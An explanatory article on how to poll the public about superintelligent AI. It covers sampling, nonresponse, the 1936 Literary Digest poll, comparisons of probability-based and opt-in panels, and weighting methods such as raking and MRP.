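# How to poll the public about superintelligent AI: sampling, question wording and the case for professional pollsters

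## Background: superintelligence, opinion polls and the first amateur surveys

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, from mathematics and engineering to strategy and persuasion. Since about 2015, polling firms, researchers and campaign groups have asked the public whether anyone should build it, whether it threatens humanity and what governments should do about it. These polls question hundreds or thousands of people and use their answers to estimate the views of a whole country. Most of the difficulty is in generalizing from the people polled to the rest of the population.

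### What the word means, and why opinion about it matters

The definition above is one of several. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, a press release from a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Other pollsters have asked about less capable AI. In 2018 GovAI, a research group on the governance of AI, asked Americans about machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The wording is in AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list of American polls. A person could welcome a machine that outperforms the average accountant but oppose building one that outthinks every scientist, so a percentage "for" or "against" means little unless the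 reader knows which machine the respondents had in mind.

Expert views of how near superintelligence is have also shifted. In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, had a one-question survey sent to 193 fellows of the main American association of AI researchers, using Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 67% expected it someday, but more than 25 years away. According to the Future of Life Institute's press release, leading experts expect it in less than ten years. Recent polls therefore ask people about something they may live with, which seemed a remote possibility at the time of the early polls.

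GovAI observed in 2019 that public opinion had shaped American debates on immigration, trade and climate change but had barely shaped the discussion of AI policy. It expected the public's influence to grow. By September 2026, the debate over whether AI could cause human extinction had reached the general news. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Voters who read that may want something done. Candidates will want to know how many such voters there are, and legislators will want to know whether the public would support a ban or a licensing law.

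Advocates also use polls to claim a mandate. The Future of Life Institute polled American adults for *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, and its president, MIT professor Max Tegmark, said in the same press release, "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." Such a claim carries political weight only if the poll's respondents resemble the adults who didn't answer.

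### The basic ideas of polling

Suppose a town librarian wants to know whether residents would like the library to open on Sundays. The *population* is everyone the librarian wants to learn about, here all the adults in town. The *sample* is the part of the population the librarian hears from.

The easy method is to leave a pile of forms on the front desk. The problem is *self-selection*, which means that people decide for themselves whether to take part. Nearly everyone who picks up a form already uses the library. With *random selection*, the librarian decides whom to ask by drawing 400 addresses by lot from a full list of the town's addresses. A household that has never borrowed a book then has the same chance of being chosen as any other.

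Even a fair draw can give a misleading result, because people can ignore the letter. If 100 of the 400 households reply, the other 300 are *nonresponse*. Their absence badly skews the result if they stayed silent because they dislike the library, but not if they think much as the repliers do.

*Weighting* is the usual correction. If retired people make up half of the replies but only a quarter of the town, the librarian counts each retired person's reply as half a reply and everyone else's as one and a half. If 80% of the retired and 40% of the others want Sunday opening, the raw result is 60% in favour and the weighted result is 50%. But weighting can correct only for traits the librarian can measure. A census gives the number of retired people in town, but not the number of keen readers. If keen readers in every age group were more likely to reply and more likely to want Sunday opening,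 the weighted figure is still too high.

### The Literary Digest poll of 1936

The most famous failure in polling, the Literary Digest's 1936 presidential poll, had a very large sample. The American magazine had polled voters by post at every presidential election since 1916, first in five states and from 1924 nationwide. *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*, by Chance, Kerr and Palmer, recounts that the magazine named the right winner in every earlier poll. In 1936 it mailed about 10 million postcards, taking most of the names from telephone directories and car registers, and almost 2.4 million came back.

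The Literary Digest published the results of its presidential poll as *Landon, 1,293,669; Roosevelt, 972,897* (1936) and told readers with some pride that the figures were "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted". They showed Alf Landon, the Republican governor of Kansas, beating President Franklin Roosevelt with 54% of the popular vote and 370 of the 531 electoral votes. Instead, Roosevelt took 61% of the popular vote and Landon won 8 electoral votes. The magazine was out of business within two years.

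Pollsters with far smaller samples had correctly predicted Roosevelt's win. Before the result was official, Time reported that George Gallup had forecast 477 electoral votes for Roosevelt and Archibald Crossley had forecast 406. Gallup polled about 50,000 people, according to DePaul University's *Forecasting the 1936 Presidential Election*, and had also predicted the Digest's own figure to within a percentage point from a sample of 3,000. He could predict the Digest's error because it came from the magazine's method rather than from chance.

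Textbooks usually blame the mailing list for the Literary Digest's wrong forecast in 1936. LibreTexts' *The Presidential Election of 1936* gives the typical explanation that people with telephones and club memberships in the Depression were rich, and the rich backed Landon. Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, tested this against a May 1937 Gallup survey that had asked people how they voted, whether they had received a Digest postcard and whether they had sent it back. Lusinchi weighted the answers to the known vote and found that 53.9% of car and telephone owners overall had supported Roosevelt, and that Landon led only among those who owned both.

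The same survey lets one split the error in two. Roosevelt won 62.5% of the votes cast for the two main candidates. Among everyone on the Digest's mailing list, Lusinchi estimates, the share was 56.6%. Among those who returned the card it was 42.9%. So:

- error from the list: 62.5 − 56.6 = 5.9 points
- error from nonresponse: 56.6 − 42.9 = 13.7 points
- total: 19.6 points

Nearly a third of Landon's supporters returned their cards, compared with about a fifth of Roosevelt's. People angry at Roosevelt's policies had a reason to reply.

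The split is an estimate from thin evidence. Only 764 people in the 1937 survey remembered receiving a postcard, and 64% of them said they had returned it, when the true rate was 24%. Lusinchi corrected for this partly by guesswork and calls the result less than definitive. An earlier rough calculation from the same survey, by the political scientist Peverill Squire, attributed more of the error to the list (11 points) than to nonresponse (7 points). In both analyses, the Digest would have named the right winner if everyone on its lopsided list had answered.

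The editors had a warning in 1928, when their poll overstated the Republican share in every state, as Chance and colleagues show. But the Republican won anyway, and nobody at the magazine saw a need to adjust. They could have adjusted the 1936 poll, because its returns also recorded how people had voted in 1932. Weighting by 1932 vote would have put Roosevelt ahead, though still with a large error.

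Professional polling predates this fiasco, though people often say the fiasco created it. Gallup had founded his institute a year earlier, in 1935, and the Digest's collapse gave him and his competitors their reputation. They called their polls "scientific", but they did not select people at random either. Gallup's interviewers filled quotas by age, sex and income, largely choosing for themselves whom to approach. Lusinchi notes that Gallup deliberately included too few women, black people and poor people, because he wanted his sample to resemble the people who vote. That may be defensible for an election, but in a poll about the future of humanity it would underrepresent people whose opinions count as much as anyone's.

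### Two surveys from 2017

Amateurs were early to the subject of superintelligence, and two surveys from 2017 show two ways of finding respondents without a polling firm.

One way to find survey respondents is to pay a company for them. In April 2017 the online publication NewCo Shift ran *Superintelligence and Public Opinion*, whose author had spent nearly $10,000 on samples from SurveyMonkey to study the public's appetite for risk. SurveyMonkey hosts online questionnaires and, for a fee, supplies people to fill them in. In *My hobby*, nablatheta, a blogger who has used paid samples as a pastime, explains that respondents answer internet polls in exchange for gift cards, and that the pollster asks their age, income and so on, then weights the answers until the sample matches the census.

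This is an improvement on the pile of forms at the library desk, because people who answer surveys for gift cards did not sign up out of strong feelings about AI. But they are still volunteers, and they may differ from their neighbours in how much time they spend online or how they feel about technology, which matters in a poll about technology. nablatheta defends the compromise on the ground that a true sample of all Americans is impossible, but that claim is too strong. Pollsters can and do draw addresses at random, though they cannot make everyone reply.

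The other way to survey opinion is to post a questionnaire online and let anyone answer. In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) published the answers of the first 14,866 people to complete a questionnaire that accompanied his new book on the future of AI, *Life 3.0*. The central question was whether they wanted superintelligent AI to exist, which he defined as "general intelligence far beyond human level". He also asked when AI would outperform humans at all intellectual tasks, who should be in control if superintelligence arrives, whether an AI helper should be conscious and whether life should spread into the cosmos. Respondents could also choose among 12 futures from the book. In *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, Conn (2017) briefly described these futures for people who had not read the book. In "Benevolent Dictator", for example, an AI runs society under strict rules and most people think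 this is a good thing.

The questions were reasonably well written. Tegmark defined superintelligence and introduced the main question with both a hope that machine intelligence could improve on everything people love about civilisation and a fear that the machines would end up in control, though he arguably expressed the hope too warmly.

The survey was an open form on the Future of Life Institute's own website. The institute's *December 2017 Newsletter* (2017) invited subscribers to take part, and its *2017 Annual Report* (2018) mentions high engagement "from our readers" and more than 50,000 people drawn to the survey by the end of the year. These were people who had bought a book about superintelligence, followed an organisation that warns about it, or heard its president on a podcast. Visitors could see the running results before they answered. The page was also available in several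 languages, so respondents were not necessarily from one country. Tegmark's stated aim was to include as many voices as possible in a conversation, and an open form suits that aim. But its results can't be used to infer what the public thinks, and adding respondents doesn't help, because a larger group of the same readers has the same leanings.

In one respect the Literary Digest was better placed. Its editors knew they had sent out 10 million cards, so they could work out that three quarters of the recipients had kept silent, and researchers could later go looking for those people. An open web survey has no list behind it. Nobody can say how many people saw the invitation and passed it by, or what they would have answered. (The two ventures had something else in common. Each Digest ballot came with a subscription form for the magazine, and Tegmark's results page ended with an invitation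 to order the book.)

Professional polls on AI already existed by then. In April 2017 Morning Consult asked 2,200 Americans 39 questions about AI, and Scherer (2017), in *Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation Though Respondents Admit Limited Knowledge*, reported that 71% supported national regulation. The same year Gallup, with Northeastern University, surveyed 3,297 people by mail. But the results AI Impacts lists from these two polls concern AI in general, not machines far beyond human ability. Tegmark had asked about such machines more directly, though with a worse sample.

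### Four requirements

A credible poll on superintelligence needs a sound sample, enough people, real answers and fair questions. The sample comes first because nothing done afterwards can fully make up for a bad one. In 1936, the Literary Digest received about 2.4 million postcards in its presidential poll and still predicted the wrong winner. A national poll usually needs only one or two thousand people, which is fewer than most newcomers expect, but it needs more if the client wants to compare small groups within the country.

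Real answers are harder to get than they were in Gallup's day. Someone paid per questionnaire may click through without reading, a bot may fill in the form, and an honest respondent who has never thought about superintelligence may make up an opinion to be polite.

The two professional polls of 2017 illustrate the problem of asking fair questions. In Morning Consult's poll, 50% agreed that AI is humanity's greatest existential threat and 31% disagreed. In the Gallup and Northeastern survey, 76% expected AI to change fundamentally how people live and work within ten years, and 77% of those, or about 59% of everyone asked, expected the change to be for the better. Americans had hardly changed their minds between the two polls, yet a campaigner could have quoted either one accurately and presented it as the country's view.

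## Drawing a sample that represents the whole country

### Choosing the population

Before the pollster draws a sample, the client has to decide whose opinions the poll should measure. American pollsters mostly choose among all adults, adult citizens, registered voters and likely voters, and the choice limits what a newspaper can report. If 65% of a sample of all adults want to ban superintelligence, a newspaper can write "65% of Americans". If the sample came from a list of registered voters, the newspaper can only write "65% of registered voters", because the poll excluded non-citizens and unregistered citizens.

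Support among registered voters can easily differ from support among all adults. Suppose 70% of registered voters want a ban, but only 50% of other adults do. If registered voters make up three quarters of all adults, support among all adults is 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 50 = 65%. A campaigner who told the press that 70% of Americans want a ban would overstate support by five points, even if every interview was sound.

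The labels are easy to miss, partly because a single firm may use several. YouGov, which runs large online opt-in panels, interviewed 1,821 adults in January 2026 for Times/YouGov's *The Times Poll* (2026) and 1,682 adult citizens in February for Economist/YouGov (2026). "Likely voters" is the vaguest label, because each pollster decides who counts. Fox News (2026), which polls registered voters, sometimes narrows the group before an election by asking about past voting, plans to vote or interest in the race. In *The Need for a Recurring Large-Scale Benchmarking Survey*, Enns, Barry and colleagues (2024) counted as likely voters people who had already voted, people certain to vote, and people who would probably vote and were very interested in the election.

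A poll that claims to give the public's view of superintelligence should cover all adults, because superintelligence would affect people whether or not they vote. A candidate deciding whether to campaign on AI needs to know what voters think. Even a survey of adults can leave some people out. The *Methodology* (2026) for a July survey by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, defines the population as adults living outside institutions, which excludes people in prisons and nursing homes. Pew also interviewed only in English and Spanish.

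### Ways of reaching people

For decades, American pollsters relied on random phone calls. A computer generates random numbers, including unlisted ones, and interviewers dial them. This method can reach almost anyone, including people who never go online, but most people don't pick up. The response rate for phone polls, meaning the share of eligible people in the sample who complete the survey, fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018, according to Pew Research Center's *Response rates in telephone surveys have resumed their decline* (2019), which partly blames robocalls and the apps that flag unknown callers as spam. In a large 2022 study, Enns and colleagues got a 1.3% response rate from their English-speaking phone sample and completed 274 random phone interviews, far fewer than they had planned. Phone polls can still be quick. Fox News, which does about three quarters of its interviews by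 phone, typically takes four days per poll and makes an average of six calls to each unanswered number. But phone polls are expensive, because the client pays interviewers to dial numbers that nobody answers.

The main alternative for random selection is to contact people by post. The US Postal Service's list of delivery addresses covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. According to AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026), for a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, the people missed include those who have only a P.O. box and those in some newly built homes. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2026) describes a survey that used this list. The contractor wrote to 19,860 households, with $2 in cash visible through the envelope. It followed up with a postcard and a letter, then sent a paper questionnaire with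 a visible $5 bill, then another copy. Everyone who took part got $10 more. After nearly five months, the survey had 5,511 interviews and a response rate of 30%. By a rough count, the cash alone came to about $175,000, or more than $30 per interview, before printing, postage and staff.

Few clients can wait five months for each poll. A probability-based panel spreads the effort of recruitment over many surveys. The organisation picks addresses at random, persuades people to join, and sends the members a questionnaire every so often, usually online. A national poll can then be done in a week. Pew Research Center invited 4,173 members of its American Trends Panel to the July 2026 survey, and 85% answered within seven days.

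Pew's cumulative response rate was 3%, which is a better figure to judge the sample by than the 85% because it also counts everyone who refused to join the panel or later quit. AP-NORC used NORC's own panel, AmeriSpeak. In its case, 24.9% of households joined the panel and 29.7% of the panelists invited completed the survey, which gives a cumulative rate of 7.4% (0.249 × 0.297). NORC puts unusual effort into recruiting, including visits to people's homes. Bilgen and Dutwin (2026), in *Using Nonprobability Survey Samples Can Be a Dangerous Gamble*, report that its staff have met half of the panelists in person. This effort makes such panels more expensive than opt-in samples, as Gallup (2026) notes.

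In an opt-in panel, members sign themselves up, often after seeing an advertisement or joining a rewards site. The panel misses people who are offline, never saw the advertisement or weren't interested. Bilgen and Dutwin give the example of a panel tied to a travel rewards programme, which will have too many frequent flyers. As with Tegmark's open web survey, no true response rate exists. Firms may instead give a completion rate, which covers only people they could already reach. In the 2022 study YouGov's was 80.7%, which is not comparable with Pew's 3%. Opt-in polls are fast, with YouGov's two in early 2026 taking four days each, and opt-in interviews are generally the cheapest a client can buy.

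A polling firm can also buy respondents from a marketplace, a company that pools the members of many opt-in panels. This is fast and cheap, and it can supply large numbers of people from small groups. But which people the sample misses depends on which panels are used, and the client may never learn which those were. EMI's *The Great AI Awareness Divide* reports that the share of respondents who had heard of ChatGPT ranged from 20% in one panel to 62% in another. In EMI's test of feelings about AI, one panel had twice as many nervous people as excited ones, while others were more evenly split. EMI sells samples blended to balance such differences, so it has a commercial reason to stress them. Still, a client who repeats a poll with a different mix of panels could easily mistake the effect of the new mix for a shift in public opinion.

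Text messages are the newest way to reach respondents. The pollster usually takes mobile numbers from a list of registered voters and texts each person a link to an online questionnaire. This misses adults who haven't registered, voters with no mobile number on the list, and people who won't open a link from a stranger. Enns and colleagues got a response rate of only 0.8% from texts but still collected 5,919 interviews, which implies a sample of about 740,000 people. Such a low rate is workable only because texts cost so little to send. Texting is also fast enough for Fox's four-day polls, in which about a quarter of the interviews come from people invited by text.

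A poll with a low response rate can still be accurate. In studies from 1997 to 2016, Pew Research Center found little relationship between response rates and accuracy. But nonresponse does skew the results on some subjects. For example, people who volunteer in their communities are more willing to answer surveys, so polls overstate volunteering even after weighting. In practice, pollsters can find out how often this happens by asking questions with known answers.

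### Pew's test of six online samples

Mercer and Lau (2023) compared the accuracy of six online samples for Pew in *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*. Between June 14 and July 21, 2021, they put the same questionnaire to about 5,000 people in each sample, 29,937 in all. Three samples came from probability-based panels recruited by post, including Pew's own. The other three were opt-in samples, one from a marketplace, one from a single panel, and one from a mix of the two. The researchers weighted all six the same way and compared the results with 28 benchmarks, mostly from large government surveys and official records. If the government figure for some habit is 10% and a sample gives 14%, the error is 4 points.

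| | Probability-based panels | Opt-in samples |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, all adults | 2.6 points | 5.8 points |
| Best and worst sample | 2.3 and 3.0 | 5.0 and 6.4 |
| Benchmarks off by more than 5 points (of 84) | 9 | 43 |
| Benchmarks off by less than 2 points (of 84) | 44 | 17 |
| Average error, ages 18 to 29 | 3.6 points | 11.2 points |
| Average error, Hispanic adults | 3.6 points | 10.8 points |

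(The 84 comes from testing 28 benchmarks on three samples of each type.)

The opt-in samples were least accurate on government benefits. On average, they overstated the share of adults who had received food stamps in the past year by 16 points, Social Security by 15, unemployment compensation by 10 and workers' compensation by 9. They understated both the share who had worked for pay in the previous week and the share who had never tried vaping by 12 points. They also included too many people with food allergies and too many in households with one car or none. Pew Research Center attributes much of this to respondents who click "yes" whatever the question. Among people aged 65 and over, few of whom did this, Pew found an average error of only 2.6 points in the opt-in samples, almost as low as in the probability-based panels.

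There were exceptions. All six samples came within 2 points on how people had voted in the 2020 presidential election. The opt-in samples did better on whether people had voted at all. Two of them came within a point of the true turnout and one was 3 points too high, while all three probability-based panels were 8 or 9 points too high. People who agree to join a panel when a letter arrives are evidently more civic-minded than other people. They may also follow the news more closely, which could give them more settled views about AI than the average adult.

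Mercer and Lau acknowledge that other benchmarks or another way of weighting might have changed the ranking, and they warn that a survey on a niche topic could turn out differently. The fieldwork is also five years old. But a client choosing between two typical products in 2021 could expect the opt-in sample to have about twice the error, and three times the error among young adults.

### The dispute over opt-in samples

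Statistical theory favors random selection. Cornesse, Blom and colleagues point out in a 2020 review that the design of a probability sample is itself a reason to trust the estimates. Estimates from an opt-in sample depend entirely on the model the pollster uses to correct them. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, has therefore advised its members not to call opt-in samples representative, and has described a margin of error for such a sample as misleading. Langer (2026), who runs a polling firm, reminded the association's conference of this in May. Not all pollsters follow the advice. The February Economist/YouGov poll, for example, gives a margin of error of 3.1 points.

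Pew's *Evaluating Online Nonprobability Surveys* (2016) compared nine opt-in samples with Pew's own randomly recruited panel. One anonymous supplier, "Vendor I", outperformed all the others and Pew's panel, and YouGov then announced that it was Vendor I. In an article whose author had earlier co-founded a probability-based panel, YouGov argued that when only about 2% of the people originally chosen answer, the sample can no longer be called truly random. It said a pollster does better to build a very large panel and pick from it a sample that resembles the country on many traits, including political interest and party as well as age and race. Pew did find widespread errors in the study's estimates for black and Hispanic adults, and YouGov accepted that this criticism had some merit but thought the problem largely fixable.

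Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that the type of sample should no longer be treated as a mark of a poll's quality. They put the response rates of the most rigorous probability-based polls at roughly 1.6% to 3.4%, and doubt that the few people who answer are just like the rest. They describe an expensive probability-based survey, conducted about two weeks before the 2020 election, that overstated Joe Biden's lead by more than 16 points. Among 355 polls from the last two months of that campaign, all 81 with probability samples overstated Biden's share. They recommend asking instead how a pollster keeps nonresponse from skewing the results and how its earlier polls compared with known figures.

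They also object to using the 2021 study against opt-in samples in general. Two of Pew's three opt-in samples relied on marketplaces, and all three used simple quotas for age, sex, race and education, although better selection methods have existed for years. This is a fair point about YouGov, whose methods the study did not test, but it is less reassuring for a client who buys an ordinary opt-in sample, because Pew chose its three to reflect common practice.

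Bilgen and Dutwin take the opposite side. They accept that opt-in polls sometimes match the results of probability-based ones, but call using them a gamble because nobody can tell beforehand which will be badly wrong. Most of the parties have something to sell or defend. Bilgen and Dutwin work for NORC, which sells access to AmeriSpeak. Enns and Marshall work for Verasight, which sells both kinds of sample. Pew runs its own panel, and YouGov's business relies on an opt-in panel.

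### The Collaborative Midterm Survey

A later comparison, which included more ways of reaching people than Pew's, suggests that the best method depends on the question. The 2022 Collaborative Midterm Survey, funded by the National Science Foundation, covered 19,820 people between late October and late November. Enns and colleagues used random phone calls, random addresses, a probability-based panel, two opt-in panels and two marketplace mixes, and also contacted registered voters by post and by text. (Enns, the lead author, is also Verasight's chief data scientist.) They weighted the samples in the same simple way and compared them on three measures for which good figures exist.

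One benchmark was the vote for the House of Representatives, where Republicans won 51.4% of the two-party vote. The probability samples of all adults put the Republican share at 51.2%, and the opt-in samples put it at 48.8%. Narrowing either group to likely voters made almost no difference. The samples drawn from lists of registered voters did worst, at about 45%. The team suspected that the cause was either how it had invited people or that some states update their lists less often than others.

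For the number of children born since 2012, however, the opt-in samples came somewhat closer to the 42.1 million on record. To see whether mixing the two types would help, the researchers repeatedly drew 1,000 respondents at random, varying the share from probability samples between 0% and 100%. The best mix for births was about 30% probability and 70% opt-in. For the House vote, a pure probability sample did best, but its advantage over a purely opt-in sample was only about two points and could have been chance.

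The benchmark closest to AI was internet access. Government figures show that 92.3% of adults have a paid connection at home and about 2% have one they don't pay for. Three of the four opt-in samples understated paid access, and their respondents were more likely to report a free connection. The researchers guess that people who sign up for online surveys are more likely to get their internet through schools, libraries and other organisations. An all-probability sample was again the most accurate, and the researchers advise anyone surveying attitudes to internet technology to recruit at least part of their sample by probability methods. That advice applies to polls about superintelligence too, though it is based on one question about household connections and none about AI.

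### Opinions have no true figure

All these tests checked polls against an independent count, such as election results or birth records. There is no such count of the Americans who want superintelligence to exist, so a client has to assume that a method that accurately measures food stamp use and vaping will also accurately measure this opinion.

Pew's opt-in samples had large errors on questions about benefits and small errors on presidential votes, and the errors on questions about superintelligence might be either large or small. Agreement between the two types of sample would be somewhat reassuring, but it wouldn't prove that either is accurate, because both could miss the same people. Neither includes many people who dislike answering surveys, and if those people also tend to distrust technology companies, both polls would understate opposition to superintelligence.

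A client can partly check whether a sample represents the country by including a few questions for which national figures are already known, preferably about technology, such as whether the household pays for internet access. If the sample's answers are far from those figures, its results on AI are less trustworthy. With a larger budget, the client can put the same question to a probability-based panel and an opt-in sample in the same week. A gap of ten points would show that the choice of sample matters for this subject, but not which figure was closer to the truth.

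### People who are offline or wary of technology

Online polls on AI can leave out people who don't use the internet, but this group is now small. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026), 97% of American adults are online. The share falls to 93% among those with a high school education or less, 91% in households with incomes under $30,000, and 89% among people aged 65 and over.

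Suppose an online poll correctly finds that 60% of internet users oppose building superintelligence. If none of the 3% of adults who are offline opposed it, the figure for all adults would be 0.97 × 60 = 58.2%. If all of them did, it would be 61.2%. Leaving them out therefore shifts the national figure by less than two points. Among people aged 65 and over, 11% are offline, so if 60% of the internet users in that group opposed it, the figure for the whole group could be anywhere from 53.4% to 64.4%. A client who wants to compare the old with the young should therefore include offline people, especially as Pew Research Center (2026) finds that AI use, like the use of earlier technologies, differs by age.

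Probability-based panels invite people by post or at the door and let members without internet access answer by phone, so they can include people whom opt-in web panels cannot reach. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2025) reports that interviewers spoke by phone to 215 of the 5,410 respondents (4%) in Pew's August 2024 survey of the public about AI. AP-NORC's share in July 2026 was about the same, at 53 of 1,165.

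People who go online but are wary of it are a much larger group and a harder problem. They have an email address and perhaps a smartphone, but they would not sign up with a survey site or tell a stranger their income. The limit calculated for offline people does not apply to them, because nobody knows how many of them there are. Weighting cannot easily correct for their absence either, since the census doesn't ask about wariness. If they are also warier of AI, as seems likely, an online poll will understate opposition to superintelligence by an unknown amount.

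Some evidence suggests that the way people are recruited affects survey results about AI. *Digital Technologies and Sampling* (2025), from the German social science institute GESIS, used a panel whose members were recruited in different ways. Its estimates of ChatGPT use and attitudes to AI varied between parts of the sample.

Random recruitment reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a wary person can also throw away a letter from Pew. Offering a paper questionnaire may help. In Pew's five-month survey, 2,694 of the 5,511 respondents answered on paper, which Pew sent them only after they had ignored the invitation to answer online. Some of them had no internet connection, but only 3% of adults lack one, far too few to account for half of the replies. A client who suspects that online polls miss wary people could mail the same questions about superintelligence to a random sample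 of addresses and see whether the people who answer on paper are more opposed than those who answer online.

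## Weighting the answers to match the population

Some groups answer more readily than others, however a pollster finds respondents, so nearly every published result is weighted. The simplest method is cell weighting, which the librarian used when counting each retired person's reply as half a reply. The pollster divides the sample into groups, or cells, and weights everyone in a cell by the cell's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

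### A poll with too many graduates

Suppose a firm asks 1,000 adults whether they oppose building superintelligence. Half of the respondents are graduates, compared with only 38% of the country's adults. Opposition is 55% among the graduates and 65% among the others.

- weight for each graduate: 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76
- weight for everyone else: 0.62 / 0.50 = 1.24
- opposition before weighting: 0.50 × 55 + 0.50 × 65 = 60%
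- opposition after weighting: 0.38 × 55 + 0.62 × 65 = 61.2%

The share of graduates in the sample was 12 points too high, but weighting moved the result by only 1.2 points because graduates and others differ by 10 points on the question. The error from having too many of one group is the surplus times the gap in opinion between that group and everyone else (here 0.12 × 10). So a group distorts a poll badly only if it is both far too large in the sample and unusual in its views.

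Weighting makes a poll somewhat less precise, because the result depends more on some people's answers than on others'. The loss is usually measured by the design effect, using a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish. Valliant's *Kish design effect* gives the formula as 1 plus the relative variance of the weights. In the example, the weights average 1 and each differs from 1 by 0.24, so the design effect is 1 + 0.24², or about 1.06. Dividing the sample size of 1,000 by that gives an effective sample size of about 946, meaning that the weighted poll is roughly as precise as a simple random sample of 946 people. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applies the same formula to a poll of 2,015 adults in *Polling on AI usage* (2026).

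The formula is an approximation. Spencer (2000) notes in *An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting* that its justification assumes no link between a person's chance of selection and their answer. The example breaks this assumption, because graduates are both more likely to be in the sample and less opposed. The penalty in real polls is usually more than 6%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,330 adults, had a design effect of 1.68 (calculated by another method), which makes it about as precise as a simple random sample of 790.

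### Raking

Dividing the population by two sexes, four age bands, four levels of education, four racial groups and four regions makes 512 cells. A poll of 1,000 people would average fewer than two people per cell and have nobody in many of them. Raking avoids this problem by using only the overall totals for each trait. The pollster adjusts the weights to match the totals for one trait, then the next, and repeats the process until all of them fit.

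Suppose 300 of the 500 graduates in the sample are men, 300 of the 500 non-graduates are women, and the country is 48% male.

1. Weighting on sex brings men from 50% of the sample down to 48%.
2. Weighting on education brings graduates down to 38%. Since most of the graduates are men, men fall to 45.7%.
3. Weighting on sex again restores men to 48% and nudges graduates up to 38.4%.
4. Weighting on education again restores graduates to 38% and leaves men at 47.9%.

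After another round or two both totals fit almost exactly. Pew Research Center and many other public pollsters rake their data as standard, according to Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*

YouGov objects that raking can badly distort results when traits overlap. People from ethnic minorities with little education are especially scarce in surveys, so minority respondents tend to be well educated. A pollster who rakes on race and education separately can match both totals and still have a sample in which minorities are, on average, better educated than everyone else. The remedy is to weight on the traits jointly. Pew Research Center does this in part by weighting on pairs of traits, such as race with education and age with sex. It also trims the largest and smallest 1% of weights so that a few unusual respondents don't count for too much.

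### Sample matching and multilevel regression

YouGov uses sample matching to make its samples resemble the country. It first draws a target sample at random from a large file that resembles the adult population, usually built from government surveys. For each person in the target, say a 58-year-old white woman in Ohio who left school at 18 and votes Republican, a computer finds the most similar person among those who answered. YouGov discards everyone left over. For GovAI's 2018 survey of Americans, which Zhang and Dafoe (2019) reported in *Artificial Intelligence*, YouGov matched 2,387 interviews down to 2,000. Matching works poorly when the most similar respondent has little in common with the target person, so firms that use it follow it with weighting or a statistical model.

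Multilevel regression with poststratification, or MRP, uses a regression to estimate each group's opinion instead of producing weights. If only three respondents are Hispanic graduates over 65, cell weighting would base that group's figure on their three answers. The regression estimates it largely from what the whole sample shows about Hispanic people, graduates and older people. Poststratification then multiplies each group's estimated opinion by its share of the population and adds up the results, the same arithmetic that gave 61.2% above.

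In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, applied MRP to responses from 2,444 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies paid survey-takers. The model accounted for age, sex, race, income, education, party, state and how each state had voted in 2020, and it estimated that 51% of American adults would support a pause on some kinds of AI research. MRP suits a poll with one central question but is laborious for a long questionnaire, because every question needs its own model. It also requires population counts for each combination of traits, so it can't include a trait for which only the overall total is known.

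### What weighting cannot repair

Suppose 20% of the country uses AI frequently, but frequent users make up 40% of the sample because people who like technology are more likely to join an online panel. Suppose also that 40% of frequent users oppose building superintelligence, compared with 65% of everyone else.

- true figure: 0.20 × 40 + 0.80 × 65 = 60%
- figure in the sample: 0.40 × 40 + 0.60 × 65 = 55%

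If AI use is unrelated to education, then frequent users make up 40% of both the graduates and the non-graduates in the sample. Giving the non-graduates more weight therefore leaves frequent users at 40% of the total and opposition at 55%. The weighted sample matches the census on education, but the poll is still five points out. If the pollster had asked about AI use and known that frequent users make up 20% of the population, weights of 0.5 for frequent users and 1.33 for the rest would have given the true result, with a design effect of 1.17.

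Real opt-in samples have errors of this kind. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy weighted more than 30,000 opt-in interviews from 2016 in many ways and compared the results with 24 benchmarks. The average error was 8.4 points before weighting and 7.6 after weighting on age, sex, race, education and region. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical faith lowered it to about 6. More elaborate methods, including matching, never beat raking by more than 0.3 points, though the researchers did not test MRP. With raking on the full set of traits, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews shrank the margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5 but left the average error at 6.3, close to the 5.8 points that Pew Research Center (2023) found in a later test of weighted opt-in samples.

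The choice of variables can also change whether a poll shows majority support for a policy. When Mercer and colleagues added the political traits to the weighting of the same set of answers, support for the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, fell from 51% to 46%.

AI use may well be a trait that demographic weighting misses. In a June 2025 poll described in Gallup's *AI*, 71% of people who used generative AI daily considered AI just another technological advance that people will learn to use, compared with 35% of those who never used it. Differences between demographic groups were small. In the 2018 survey, 45% of people with programming experience supported developing human-level AI, compared with 23% of people without it. Zhang and Dafoe could not explain this gap by age, education, income or the other traits they tested.

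Samples also differ widely in their share of ChatGPT users. Across the commercial panels that EMI compared, it ranged from 35% to 65%. At the end of 2023, GESIS found that regular ChatGPT use was twice as common among Germans who joined its panel through Facebook and Instagram advertisements as among those from a random sample, the same ratio as in the invented example. Attitudes to AI differed less than use did, by a relative average of 15% compared with 37%, so a sample with too many users need not produce an equally large error in opinion.

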